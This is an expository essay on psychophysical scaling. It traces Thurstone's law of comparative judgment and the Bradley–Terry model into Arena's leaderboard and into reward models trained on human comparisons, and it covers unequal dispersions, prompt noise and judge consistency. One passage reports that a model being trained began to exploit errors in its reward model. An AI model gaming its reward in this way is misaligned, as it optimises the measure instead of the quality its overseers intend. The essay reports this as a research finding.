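# Psychophysical scaling and human comparisons of AI outputs

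## How comparisons become a scale

Psychophysics is the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, and psychophysical scaling is the part that turns people's judgments into numbers. The classical experiments used weights, tones and patches of grey, so each judgment could be compared with a physical measurement. No instrument measures the quality of handwriting or of an essay, but people can say which of two specimens is better. In the early twentieth century, American psychologists began to build scales from such choices, Edward Thorndike for handwriting and Milo Hillegas for English composition. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) supplied the theory those scales had lacked, with an equation that converts the share of judges who prefer one item to another into a distance between the two.

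Developers now use a similar procedure to rank AI models or train them. People compare two answers from the models, and a statistical model converts their choices into numbers. In most of this work, the statistical model is closely related to the simplest version of Thurstone's law and rests on much the same assumptions.

### From noticeable differences to fluctuating impressions

The older unit of perception was the just noticeable difference, the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can detect. The same person detects a given increase on some trials and misses it on others, so experimenters define the unit as the increase that people judge correctly in a conventional proportion of trials, usually 75%. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone restated Weber's law to say that, for a given kind of stimulus, the ratio between two magnitudes that people tell apart in a fixed proportion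 of attempts is constant. If people pick out 102 grams as heavier than 100 in three trials out of four, they should do equally well with 204 and 200. Under Fechner's law, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Both laws require a physical magnitude, so neither can be applied to the quality of handwriting, which has none.

Thurstone also used the inconsistency in people's judgments, but applied it to things with no physical magnitude. Decades later, in *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled that the idea came from teaching. Comparing weights bored him, so he asked his students which of two offences seemed more serious, or which of two nationalities they would rather associate with. He tabulated the proportion who chose each item over each other item, then looked for a theory that could restore any entries erased from the table.

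Thurstone's theory starts from the observation that the same specimen seems better on some occasions than on others. Quality can be pictured as a line, with better essays further to the right. Each time a judge reads essay A, it seems to lie at some point on that line. Thurstone called the reaction that produces this impression a discriminal process. He deliberately left the term empty because it made no difference to him whether the process was neural, chemical or something else. Over many readings, the points scatter around a centre in a normal distribution, or bell curve.

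The essay's scale value, S, is its average position on the line. Its discriminal dispersion, σ, is the standard deviation of those positions. An essay that always seems about equally good has a small dispersion, and an ambiguous one has a large dispersion. For a pair of essays, the correlation r measures how far their deviations from their scale values move together within a single judgment. For example, a judge in a generous mood who overrates A will probably overrate B a moment later.

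### The law and its five cases

On any one occasion the judge prefers A if A's momentary position lies to the right of B's. The gap between the two positions also varies from occasion to occasion. Its average is the difference between the scale values, and its standard deviation follows from the usual rule for the difference of two correlated quantities. The proportion of judgments in favour of A is the part of that distribution that lies above zero. Reading the relation backwards, from proportion to distance, gives the law of comparative judgment:

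S1 − S2 = x12 · √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

Here x12 is the normal deviate of the observed proportion, which is the number of standard deviations paired with that proportion in a table of the bell curve. It is 0 for a proportion of 50% and about 1 for 84%. The square root is the standard deviation of the gap, so a 60% preference means a smaller distance between two steady items than between two ambiguous ones.

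The equation has no term for a correct answer. The proportions record how often judgments agree with one another, so a scale built from them can only be checked for internal consistency. For a single judge, Thurstone defined the scale as whatever spacing of the specimens makes the scatter normal, so he did not count the normal curve as an assumption. That definition can fail, because a spacing that makes the scatter normal for one specimen must also do so for its neighbours. He proposed trying rectangular and triangular distributions on the same data to see whether the normal curve left the smallest errors.

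In full generality the equation is useless, since each pair could have its own correlation and every new observation would bring a new unknown with it. Thurstone set out five cases that make it workable:

- Case I: one judge compares every pair many times, and the correlation is the same for all pairs.
- Case II: many judges compare each pair once, and the quality they perceive in an item varies normally from judge to judge.
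- Case III: the correlation is zero, while dispersions may differ.
- Case IV: the correlation is zero and dispersions differ only a little, so that a simple linear equation is a good approximation.
- Case V: the correlation is zero and all dispersions are equal.

The more assumptions we make, the fewer specimens we need. With n specimens there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair gives one equation. Case I has 2n − 1 unknowns, so it needs at least five specimens, which give ten equations for nine unknowns. Case IV needs at least four. In Case V only the scale values are unknown, so three specimens give one more equation than there are unknowns, and the extra equation can be used as a check.

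Case V is also easy to work by hand. With the common dispersion as the unit, the square root becomes √2, or 1.414. If 76% of judges prefer essay A to essay B, the normal deviate is 0.706, and multiplying it by 1.414 gives about 1.0. Essay A therefore lies one dispersion above essay B, which means the gap between their averages is as large as the typical variation in how good either essay seems. If 76% of judges also prefer B to a third essay, C, then A should lie 2.0 units above C. Dividing 2.0 by 1.414 and looking up the result in a normal table predicts that 92% of judges will prefer A to C. If only 80% do, at least one Case V assumption is wrong.

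The distance depends on those assumptions as much as on the votes. If the correlation were 0.5 instead of zero, the same 76% would mean a distance of 0.71, and if it were −0.5, the distance would be 1.22. Lopsided results are also poor evidence about distance. Near 99%, a single changed vote greatly changes the normal deviate, and Thurstone's recommended weighting gives a 99% result about a ninth of the weight of a 55% result from the same number of judgments.

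### The Bradley–Terry model

Statisticians and AI developers mostly use a different curve. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave it its standard form in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each item one score, u, and sets the probability that item i beats item j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ui − uj))

This formula uses the logistic function where Thurstone used the normal curve. The logarithm of the odds that i wins equals the difference between the two scores. A 76% preference means odds of 3.17 to 1 and a score difference of 1.15. Two such steps give odds of about 10 to 1, or a 91% preference, where Case V predicted 92%. An experimenter would need roughly two thousand votes on that one pair to tell the two predictions apart, so the choice between the curves seldom matters in practice.

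The two models' shared assumptions matter more. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an equivalent way to generate such choices by adding random noise to each item's score and picking the item with the higher total. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, but it is independent from item to item and has the same spread for all of them, as in Thurstone's assumptions of zero correlation and equal dispersions. Both models also use only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any predictions.

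The model is attractive because it summarizes many comparisons with few numbers. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, each with its own preference proportion, and the model replaces all these proportions with 99 free numbers. It can then predict the result for two items that nobody has compared, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them. But any pattern in the proportions that 99 numbers cannot reproduce becomes error in the scores.

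### Votes on Arena

The best-known public use of the model is Arena, a site that researchers at Berkeley and their colleagues opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because they saw no way to hold so many users to a consistent grading standard, whereas anyone can pick the better of two answers. Thorndike faced much the same problem with his handwriting judges.

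Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes how voting works as of late 2026. A user types a prompt of their own choosing, two unnamed models respond, and the user votes for the response they prefer. The site then reveals the models' names and draws new models for the next turn. Arena's *How It Works* tells users to decide which answer "best fits your needs" and doesn't list qualities to weigh. The site has also let users call a tie or reject both answers. Voters are unpaid, which LMArena, as the company was called in 2025, considered a strength because people judge answers to questions they care about.

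Thurstone needed a proportion for every pair of specimens, and therefore many judgments of each pair. But on Arena, almost every pair of answers gets a single vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. For a time, other people could vote on the same video clips, but in March 2026 the site restricted those votes to the prompt's author as well. A proportion exists only for a pair of models, pooled over thousands of different prompts and voters. The item on the scale is therefore a model, whose answers vary, and its dispersion covers much more than one judge's changing impression of one text.

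Arena converts votes to scores by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. It first used Elo ratings, the running tally used in chess, but switched because the Bradley–Terry model gives better statistical estimates. The software looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Each vote adds a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the scores gave to that outcome. If a model has a 76% chance of winning, its win adds 0.27 and its loss adds 1.43. The software adjusts all the scores together to minimise the total penalty. It also gives less weight to match-ups that occur often, so that a heavily sampled model does not dominate the result.

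A 2026 listing from Arena put its top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 1506 points and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, a small model that costs a fraction as much, at 1306. If the points follow the chess convention, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, people would prefer Claude in 76% of comparisons, ignoring ties. Under Case V, that percentage would place the two models one dispersion apart.

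The plain model is no longer the whole procedure. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, added terms for an answer's length and for its headers, bold type and lists. The log-odds of a win become

ui − uj + β · (difference in the feature)

and the software estimates β, the effect of the feature, along with the scores. If longer answers win more often whoever wrote them, β takes up that advantage and the scores lose it. The same device now handles biases in the voting situation. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since March 2026 the site has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began to count those votes. Two distortions came to light. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each.

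Arena filters votes before scaling them. According to its *FAQ*, it counts only votes that users cast before they learn the models' names. It also drops votes from accounts with statistically odd voting patterns, conversations in which the user tries to make a model identify itself, and surplus copies of very common prompts. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the rankings. Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, has relied largely on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another try, rather than on votes alone.

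### Comparisons that train a reward model

The other use is less visible and has more influence on how models behave. Developers train a reward model on human comparisons to score responses, then use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. Much as on Arena, a person sees one prompt with two candidate responses and marks the better one, but the items on the scale are responses rather than models. In Fang and colleagues' formulation, the probability that response i beats response j is still the logistic function of a difference, now r(i) − r(j), where r is a neural network that takes a prompt and its response and returns a number. Training adjusts the network so that its numbers make the recorded choices likely.

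The network can therefore score responses that no person has seen, including responses to new prompts. Thurstone needed judges to compare a new essay with the old ones before he could place it on his scale, whereas a reward model scores a new response by its resemblance to those already compared. Any error in what the model learned from the original comparisons carries over to its later scores.

Arena has combined the two uses. Its AutoEval system, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to July 30, 2026, uses a reward model trained on millions of the site's votes. The reward model scores two responses to each prompt, and the system converts the difference into a fractional vote, which enters the usual ranking calculation. Arena tested AutoEval on models released after the training data ended and found a correlation above 0.98 with the rankings from live votes. For pairs of models more than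 15 points apart, it picked the higher-ranked one every time. The result shows that people's votes are regular enough to predict, but it cannot show that they measure quality, because a reward model that had learned the voters' biases along with their tastes would score just as well on this test.

### What the scale takes for granted

Converting votes into scores relies on five assumptions: equal dispersions, independence, interchangeable judges, a single dimension of quality, and no influence of context. Thurstone doubted nearly all of them.

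Thurstone thought equal dispersions were tolerable for "rough measurement" such as the handwriting scales, but wrote that nobody should assume them "without experimental test". He expected Case IV, which allows unequal dispersions, to become the working tool. Bradley–Terry users instead assume equal dispersions, although an AI answer in an unfamiliar field is surely harder to place on the scale than a plain factual reply, and methods for estimating unequal dispersions exist.

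He saw two opposing effects that could keep a judge's impressions of two specimens from being independent. A good mood raises the judge's opinion of both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, makes it negative. He guessed that contrast would be weak for things as complex as handwriting and set the correlation to zero, acknowledging that this was a hunch.

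Case II replaces the single observer with a group, which requires assuming that judges are interchangeable. Thurstone called this assumption safe as long as the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. By the 1950s he was more doubtful. He wrote that nobody should expect liking for oysters or artichokes to follow a bell curve, because some people love them and others cannot stand them. An average over such a group describes a taste that few of its members hold. Arena's engineers report the same difficulty with AI answers, since different users value different qualities.

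Thurstone's experimenter keeps comparisons on a single dimension by telling the judges beforehand which quality to compare. Asking voters which AI output "best fits your needs" specifies very little. One voter may choose based on accuracy and another on tone, and the same voter may switch between the two from pair to pair. If the deciding quality changes with the pair, preferences can be circular, as in rock–paper–scissors, in which case no set of scores can reproduce them.

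Finally, the equation leaves out the circumstances of the comparison, such as which item came first, what the judge had just read and what else was on the screen. Thurstone knew that how heavy a weight feels or how dark a grey looks depends on the items around it. He hoped that judgements of small differences between complex specimens would not be affected in this way, but the advantage of the left-hand answer on Arena is evidence that they sometimes are.

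## When some responses are harder to judge than others

Most readers will rate a correct one-line answer to a factual question about equally. A poem may delight one reader and irritate the next, and the same reader may change their mind about it within a day. In Thurstone's terms, the poem has the larger dispersion. Case V and the Bradley–Terry model don't allow dispersions to differ. Thurstone showed in 1927 how unequal dispersions distort a scale, and in 1932 he published a way to estimate them and gauge their effect.

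### Equal shares, unequal distances

Psychologists treated it almost as an axiom that differences noticed equally often are equal in size, and the quality scales of the time rested on this principle. By that principle, if 71% of judges prefer specimen B to specimen A, and 71% prefer C to B, B lies halfway between A and C. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) used three handwriting specimens to show that the principle holds only if the dispersions are equal.

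Suppose judges find B harder to place than A, and C harder still, with dispersions of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. B's scale value is one unit above A's, and C's is 1.5 units above B's. With zero correlation, the normal deviate for each pair is the distance divided by the standard deviation of the gap:

B over A: 1 / √(1² + 1.5²) = 0.555

C over B: 1.5 / √(1.5² + 2.25²) = 0.555

In a standard normal table, 0.555 corresponds to 71%. Judges notice both differences equally often, although C is 1.5 times as far from B as A is. This is because the distance and both dispersions are 1.5 times as large in the upper pair as in the lower one, and enlarging two curves together doesn't change the proportion in which they overlap. Case V would convert each 71% to a distance of 0.78 and place B midway between A and C.

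Thurstone also gave the converse case, in which two equal distances produce unequal shares. In his example, A and B are easy to judge and C is hard, while B and C have the same scale value, well above A's. He estimated that B would beat A in perhaps 90 or 95% of judgments, but that C would beat A in only 70 or 80%, because many of C's impressions fall among A's. When compared with each other, B and C would each win half the time. A large dispersion pulls all of an item's results toward 50%, so the item looks worse than it is against weaker items and better than it is against stronger ones.

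Lifted weights come close to having equal dispersions. The cylinders look alike, and careful experimenters even keep them at the same temperature so that warmth from handling doesn't reveal which one is the standard. Nobody can standardize essays like that. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement* (1927), Thurstone used the dispersion of one chosen stimulus as the unit of his scale and let the others differ. He pointed out that nobody can observe a single dispersion, because every judgment involves two stimuli and so combines their dispersions.

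### Thurstone's test with thirteen nationalities

He published his way of separating them in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932). He gave 250 pupils at a Chicago high school a printed list of all 78 possible pairs of thirteen nationalities, races and religions, which he called nationalities for short. The pupils had to underline the group in each pair that they would rather associate with, even if they were guessing.

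He fitted Case V first. It gave Canadians a scale value of 0.97 and Spaniards −0.35, which predicts that 82.5% of pupils would prefer Canadians to Spaniards; 79.9% did. Over all 78 pairs, the predicted and observed percentages differed by an average of 3.55 percentage points.

Thurstone next looked for a sign that dispersions differed. Suppose one list gives the normal deviates from comparing the English with every other group, and a second gives those from comparing the Canadians with the same groups. Under Case V the two lists should differ by a constant, so a plot of one against the other should have a slope of one. Several of Thurstone's plots had other slopes, and he suspected that differing dispersions were the reason.

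The slopes also gave him a way to estimate the dispersions. An ambiguous item gets results near 50% against everyone, so its normal deviates bunch together. Let Vi be the standard deviation of the normal deviates for item i. When dispersions don't differ much, √(σi² + σk²) is close to (σi + σk)/√2. Thurstone treated the opponent's dispersion, σk, as equal to the average, which he set to 1. The normal deviate for item i against item k is then roughly √2(Si − Sk)/(σi + 1). The opponents are nearly the same for every item, so Vi must be inversely proportional to σi + 1, and

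σi = a/Vi − 1, where a = 2n/Σ(1/V)

Requiring the n dispersions to average 1 determines a, which was 0.985 in these data. The English had a V of 0.426, which gives them a dispersion of 1.31, about a third above the average.

Thurstone used these dispersions to recalculate the scale values under Case III, and the average error fell from 0.0355 to 0.0249. The largest dispersion was for Jews, the group for which Case V had also produced the largest errors. He concluded that the pupils' attitudes toward Jews varied more than their attitudes toward any other group on the list. Each pupil judged each pair only once, so the dispersions reflect disagreement among pupils more than inconsistency in any one pupil's judgments.

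The comparison favoured Case III because it had more free parameters. For thirteen items, with the origin fixed, Case V has twelve, and Case III adds twelve dispersions. Thurstone judged both cases on the data he had fitted them to, with no pairs or pupils held out, so the extra parameters would probably have reduced the error even if all the dispersions had been equal. He also conceded that the errors in his dispersions were "undoubtedly large".

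Still, the size of the errors suggests that something was wrong with Case V. With 250 pupils, chance alone would move an observed proportion by about 0.025 on average when opinion is evenly split, and by about 0.020 when it splits 80 to 20. Case V's errors were clearly larger than that, while Case III's were about as large as chance would explain. Unequal dispersions are the most likely cause, though Case III's extra parameters could have compensated for some other problem, such as pupils judging different pairs on different grounds.

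### What a test of fit can miss

In the second part of *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1951), the statistician Frederick Mosteller showed what happens when Case V is applied to a full table of comparisons in which one item has an unusual dispersion. Only that item is misplaced, and the others keep their correct spacing. The unusual dispersion shrinks or stretches every other item's distance from that item by the same factor, so the other items' positions relative to one another stay correct. This depends on the table being complete. If some items are often compared with the unusual one and others never are, the distortion no longer affects them equally.

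The third part of Mosteller's *Remarks* gives a test of whether Case V fits. The experimenter fits the scale, works out the proportion it predicts for each pair, and converts the predicted and observed proportions into angles, which makes chance errors about the same size at every level. If Case V is true, the sum of the squared differences between the angles, divided by their expected size, follows a chi-square distribution. Mosteller tried the test on the American League's 1948 baseball season, in which eight teams played about 22 games per pairing. The statistic was 14.8 with 21 degrees of freedom, a rather good fit, so one number for each team was enough to account for how often it beat each of the others.

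A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Mosteller warned that the test will probably miss a single item with an unusual dispersion if that item lies near the average of the set. There, its shortened distances from the items above and below cancel out, so Case V puts it in about the right place. The predicted preference shares are still wrong, because the scale makes that item's comparisons look more one-sided than they are.

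The test can also miss large errors when samples are small. For three closely matched items and 48 judgments of each pair, Mosteller calculated that an error of 12.5 percentage points in one proportion raises the chance of rejecting Case V from 5% to only 16%. By the same formula, the error must be about 24 points for an even chance of rejection. A few years later R. Darrell Bock, in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons*, added that the test neglects correlations between errors. When the same people judge all the pairs, as Thurstone's pupils did, a sample that happens to contain many admirers of one item will distort all of that item's results together. The test then accepts Case V too readily.

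A poor fit also doesn't show what caused it. Unequal dispersions can stop the distances from adding up as Case V requires, and so can judgments that draw on several qualities at once. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to fit the dispersions too and see whether any misfit remains. By Mosteller's count, this requires at least five items, which give ten proportions for eight unknowns. Four items give only as many proportions as unknowns, so they can't reveal a misfit.

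Gulliksen (1958), in *Comparatal dispersion, a measure of accuracy of judgment*, measured ambiguity for pairs of items rather than for individual items. He treated the entire square-root term in Thurstone's law as one quantity and estimated its relative size for different pairs of foods, along with the foods' scale values. This quantity still includes the correlation, but it doesn't show which of the two foods is hard to judge.

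### Three responses to one prompt

An invented example shows how the assumption could mislead someone who ranks AI responses. Response A is mediocre, with a scale value of 0. Response B is sound and conventional, with a scale value of 1. Response C is more original and slightly better on average, at 1.2, but readers vary widely in what they make of it. A and B have dispersions of 1, and C has a dispersion of 3. With zero correlation, Thurstone's law gives these results:

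| Pair | Distance | Standard deviation of the gap | Share who prefer the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1.0 | 1.41 | 76% |
| C over A | 1.2 | 3.16 | 65% |
| C over B | 0.2 | 3.16 | 52.5% |

Now suppose that people compare B and C only with A. Case V converts 76% into a distance of 1.0 and 65% into a distance of 0.54, so it ranks B well above C. It also predicts that 63% of people would prefer B to C, when in fact a small majority would prefer C. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same order and almost the same prediction.

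More votes do not help, since the shares in the table are already exact. Comparing B and C directly helps only partly. If all three pairs are compared equally often, B wins 62% of its comparisons and C wins 59%. Both models still put B first, though by much less, because B's larger advantage against A outweighs C's narrow win over B.

The direction of the error depends on the opponent. A new response D, with a scale value of 3 and a dispersion of 1, would beat B 92% of the time and C 72% of the time. If people compared B and C only with D, Case V would place C 1.2 units above B, six times the true distance. A response that divides readers is therefore placed too low when compared with weak answers and too high when compared with strong ones, so its rank depends partly on which opponents it was given.

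### Reward models that estimate a dispersion

It is harder to establish whether human judgments of AI responses behave this way. Public datasets in which several people judged the same pair contain many split votes, but a vote may split because the responses are about equally good or because one is better but hard to judge. The share of votes for a single pair is not enough to tell which.

Several groups have built reward models that could in principle do so. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gaussian reward model, a neural network that returns an average and a standard deviation for each response. The predicted share of votes between two responses follows from their averages and standard deviations exactly as in Case III. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can express disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together.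 When Fang and colleagues trained such a model on the share of annotators who preferred each response, the gaps between its scores were smaller than when they trained it on the majority's choice.

The added standard deviation made little difference to accuracy. Fang and colleagues trained Gaussian and Bradley–Terry models on the same votes and tested them on two benchmarks: RewardBench, in which a reward model has to pick the better of two responses, and PPE-P. After training on the MultiPref dataset, the Gaussian model scored 73.2% on RewardBench against 71.7% for the Bradley–Terry model, but 57.7% against 59.3% on PPE-P. After training on another dataset, HelpSteer3, it scored slightly lower than the Bradley–Terry model on both benchmarks. According to Fang and colleagues, Evan Frick's 2025 Berkeley thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*, also found that the two kinds of model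 performed about equally well.

The estimated standard deviations were also hard to interpret because they rose and fell closely with the estimated averages, so they added little separate information about ambiguity. A version also trained on whether each response passed two fixed quality thresholds performed better and weakened that correlation. However, the threshold labels came from other AI models, and the plain Gaussian and Bradley–Terry models were trained without them.

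*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Its network also returns an average and a standard deviation, and it picked the better response in 84.2% of RewardBench comparisons, against 82.9% for a Bradley–Terry model. But averaging the scores of five ordinary Bradley–Terry models raised accuracy to 84.8%, using about five times as much computation. A gain of this size therefore doesn't require a separate dispersion for each response.

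Sun and colleagues also tested how their model responded to noisy judgments. They reversed the recorded choice in part of the training data and measured how much the model's reward distributions for different responses overlapped. The overlap grew as the reversed fraction approached one half, where the labels carry no information, and shrank beyond it, where most labels agree on the reversed preference. The overlap thus reflected inconsistency in the data as a whole. Measuring this is easier than identifying the particular responses that people find ambiguous, which would be the counterpart of Thurstone's dispersions.

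The overlap was also larger for material unlike the training data, including legal questions and Japanese text, so it reflects both human inconsistency and the model's unfamiliarity with a topic. This may not matter for training another model, because a penalty for uncertain scores can help even if nobody knows how much of the uncertainty comes from the judges. When Sun and colleagues subtracted such a penalty, the model they were training kept improving for longer before it began to exploit errors in the reward. With an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward, its performance peaked after about 600 steps.

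### Noise that comes from the prompt

Some comparisons are difficult because of the request. If a user writes "make this better" without saying what the text is for, every response will be hard to judge, including the plain ones. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this with a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise level, q:

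P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ri − rj)/q)

Here ri and rj are the qualities of two responses to the same prompt. A larger q brings all the preference shares for that prompt closer to 50%. If q is 3.4 times as large for a vague prompt as for a clear one, a quality difference that gives the better response 80% of votes on the clear prompt gives it only 60% on the vague one.

Prompt noise, unlike the noise of a single ambiguous response, shrinks all the gaps for a prompt by the same factor. The order of the responses stays correct, and the ordinary equal-noise model fits that prompt's votes perfectly, so no test of fit on those votes can detect the noise. It misleads people when they compare gaps across prompts and take a small gap on a vague prompt to mean that the responses were nearly equal in quality.

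Votes alone cannot correct this. As Khorasani and colleagues point out, multiplying q and every r for a prompt by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues proved a narrower result, that a Gaussian reward model's predictions stay the same if one adds a constant to all the averages, or multiplies all the averages and standard deviations by a common factor. These changes affect only the scale's origin and unit. Thurstone set both by convention and could still estimate which nationalities had the larger dispersions. But people compare AI responses only with other responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own origin and unit. Researchers can in principle use votes to tell whether one response to a prompt is noisier than another, but to tell whether one prompt is noisier than another, they must also assume something about how the prompts are related.

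Khorasani and colleagues also used annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred the winning response. They proved that if those ratings corresponded to known differences in quality, certain sets of comparisons on one prompt would determine its noise level. A single pair of responses could never determine it, and most prompts in their training data had only one pair. They therefore trained one small network to predict q from features of the prompt, and kept its estimates between one half and two. They do not treat these estimates as measures of annotation noise alone, because differences in response length can be enough to make one prompt's estimated q larger than another's.

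Models trained with the full method beat models trained with a standard method in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, as judged by an AI reward model. The full method also used the strength ratings and corrected for response length, so the win rates can't be used to determine how much modelling prompt noise contributed.

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict a separate set of Bradley–Terry scores for each prompt. On about 41,000 held-out votes, these scores predicted people's choices much better than one average leaderboard did. So part of what looks like random variation in a model's performance is a systematic difference between prompts. But when all the predicted scores for a prompt are close together, we can't know from the votes whether the models answered about equally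 well or their answers were hard to tell apart, because either would produce the same pattern.

Noise can also come from the judge. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) give each annotator a scale factor, and annotators with larger factors choose the higher-reward response more reliably. A split vote may therefore reflect an ambiguous response, a vague prompt or careless annotators, and a model that allows for only one of these causes will attribute the effects of the others to it.

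### Why one vote per pair is too little

Thurstone could estimate dispersions because 250 pupils compared each nationality with twelve others. This gave him twelve fairly precise proportions for each nationality, and he estimated its dispersion from the spread among them. In much of the data used to train reward models, a response is compared with one other response and judged once, so there is no spread to measure.

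The researcher needs to compare more responses to the same prompt, because repeating the vote on that pair would not be enough. Even a million judgments of two responses yield only one number, the distance divided by the combined dispersion, and any distance can produce that number with a suitable dispersion. Mosteller's count applies here too, so the researcher needs at least four responses to estimate unequal dispersions and at least five to test the result.

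Each pair also needs many judgments. Under Case V, the results for B over A and C over B in the example imply that 78% of people prefer C to A, but the true figure is 65%. An experimenter would need about 260 judgments of each pair, close to 800 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that discrepancy at the usual 5% level. C's dispersion in the example is three times that of the other responses, and a smaller difference in dispersion would take more judgments to detect.

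A reward model can partly avoid the need for repeated votes on each response because it learns from similar responses. If votes on poems are less predictable than votes on factual answers, the model may learn to give poems a larger dispersion, even if each poem received only one vote. But it can only measure how predictable the votes are given what it has learned about quality. Suppose readers consistently prefer poems that rhyme and the model has not learned this. It will predict the votes poorly and assign a large dispersion to poems on which readers largely agree.

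For this reason, the null results with Gaussian reward models are poor evidence that dispersions are equal. They show that adding a dispersion to the model seldom improves its predictions when the data contain little information about dispersions. A direct test would apply Thurstone's design to AI responses, with perhaps five responses to one prompt and 250 judgments of each of the ten pairs, or 2,500 judgments in total. None of these studies collected comparable data, so unequal dispersions in people's judgments of AI responses remain largely unmeasured, though very plausible.

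Dispersion is easier to estimate for whole models than for single responses. Many pairs of models on Arena have been compared often enough to give a usable proportion, and each model has been compared with many others, so an analyst could estimate a dispersion for every model much as Thurstone did for every nationality. That dispersion would still mix differences between prompts and voters with variation in the model's own answers.

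## One judge, many judges or many prompts

Case I of Thurstone's law uses one observer's repeated judgments of a pair, and Case II replaces them with single judgments from many people. Thurstone thought this substitution was "probably safe" for lifted weights, because a cylinder's apparent weight should vary across a group much as it does for one person from lift to lift. He was less sure about handwriting and English composition, where he assumed that prejudices about particular features don't split the group.

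Many features of AI responses could divide readers in this way. Suppose half of a group likes a warm, encouraging tone and the other half finds it irritating. Response A is warm, response B is blunt, and each reader picks the response in their preferred tone 90% of the time. Case V would place A 1.81 dispersions above B for the first half and 1.81 below B for the second. The combined votes split 50–50, so Case V gives a distance of zero for the whole group. It would give the same result if the two responses were so hard to tell apart that everyone guessed.

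Asking each reader twice would distinguish the readers with firm tastes from the guessers. A person who picks one response with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% for the readers with firm tastes and 50% for the guessers. Two readers drawn at random from either group agree half the time. This suggests a test of Case II. If judges are interchangeable, two people should agree with each other about as often as one person agrees with their own earlier answer.

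### Three sources of variation

A leaderboard also pools many prompts. Let d be the average gap in perceived quality between two models' answers. On a single vote the gap departs from d because of the judge's passing impression, the judge's lasting tastes and the prompt. If the three departures are independent and normal, the share of votes for the better model is

Φ(d / √(σ²occasion + σ²judge + σ²prompt))

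where Φ converts a normal deviate into a proportion. With d and all three standard deviations equal to 1, the share is 72%. One judge with average tastes, answering one typical prompt repeatedly, would prefer the better model's answer 84% of the time. The quality gap is the same, but a scale built from the leaderboard's 72% would make it look little more than half as large.

Each source needs its own design:

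| Source of variation | Hold fixed | Vary |
|---|---|---|
| One judge's inconsistency | The judge, the prompt and both responses | The occasion |
| Differences between judges | The prompt and both responses | The judge, with at least two answers from each |
| Differences between prompts | The judges and both models | The prompt, with several answers from each model |

With many judges, each judge must vote more than once on the same comparison, because a single round of votes mixes lasting differences between people with each person's inconsistency. With many prompts, the model must answer each prompt several times, because it may answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. On Arena, the author of a prompt casts the only vote on it, so nobody can separate variation within judges, between judges and between prompts.

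A study can easily confuse one judge's inconsistency with disagreement between judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested human consistency by showing a pair to one annotator in one order and to a different annotator in the reverse order, to stop people from repeating a remembered answer. It concluded that even qualified evaluators struggle to maintain consistent preferences. But no one judged the same pair twice, so the mismatches could equally come from people with stable but different tastes, or from the change of order.

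### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a retest of the kind Case I requires. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. After three days, ten people judged 75 pairs again without seeing their first choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called one slightly better.

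Ten people is a very small sample. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could be from about 57% to 78%. The gap between "much better" and "slightly better" is in the expected direction, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may be changes to a tie rather than reversals.

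People are more consistent than a 68% repeat rate suggests, because both answers contain error. If people picked their favourite in each pair 80% of the time, their two answers would match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Under Case V, an 80% preference is a distance of 1.2 dispersions, a clear difference in quality.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) report a larger retest in *Moral Change or Noise?*, but it did not use AI outputs. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions, so each judged every repeated pair six to ten times. On average, they departed from their more common answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight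 features favoured the same patient, and higher when the features were evenly divided.

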